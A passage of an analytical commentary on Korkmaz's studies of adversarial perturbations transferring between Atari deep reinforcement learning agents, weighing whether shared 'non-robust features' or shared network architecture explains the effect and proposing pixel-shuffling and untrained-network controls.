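Elastic-net perturbations from another game did far more harm than noise in all six games, while Carlini–Wagner perturbations clearly did so in only three. The paper's table doesn't list the source games. If each entry is for the most damaging of several source games, it overstates the harm an attacker could expect from a randomly chosen one.

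Repeating one perturbation sometimes did more harm than computing a new one for each state, because a constant bias can ruin an episode even if each mistake is minor. In JamesBond, the new perturbations caused many different mistakes, while the repeated one kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, 71 per cent of the changed actions became the same action, and the agent got stuck where almost any other action would have freed it.

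A perturbation computed on an ordinary CrazyClimber agent also had an impact of 0.55 on a RoadRunner agent trained with the defence by Zhang and colleagues, and 0.66 on a defended Pong agent. Noise had an impact of about 0.02 on both.

### Shared by the games or by the networks

Korkmaz concludes that the games contain similar "non-robust features", patterns that help an agent choose actions but that tiny changes can alter. The results fit this explanation but also fit others. For example, the agents had the same kind of network and learning algorithm, so the networks may respond strongly to certain patterns whichever game they learned.

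A further experiment tested four variants of double DQN in Pong. Perturbations from another game had an impact of at least 0.97 on all of them. But the variants process images in basically the same way and differ in how they replay past experience and combine information near the output. Pong agents are also so fragile that this test can hardly distinguish between explanations.

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) gives reason to doubt that the perturbations need to match any particular feature. Simple image changes made without access to the policy often did as much harm as computed ones. In BankHeist, rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 1.00 and shifting it one pixel in each direction had an impact of 0.99, compared with 0.98 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. These agents had always seen the game drawn in the same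 position, so many kinds of structured change may degrade their play, including a pattern from another game.

Gaussian noise is a weak control for this because it spreads small, unrelated changes over the whole image. A perturbation of the same Euclidean length that changes only 1 per cent of the pixels can change each of them ten times as much. This might explain why the elastic-net perturbations carried over more reliably than the Carlini–Wagner ones.

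Shuffling the pixels of an elastic-net perturbation would preserve the sizes of its changes but destroy their spatial pattern. If the shuffled version did as much harm in the second game, the damage would not depend on a feature the games share. If only the original worked, the next test would use perturbations computed on untrained networks with the same architecture. If these also worked, that would suggest the effect comes from the networks' architecture, since untrained networks have learned nothing about any game.
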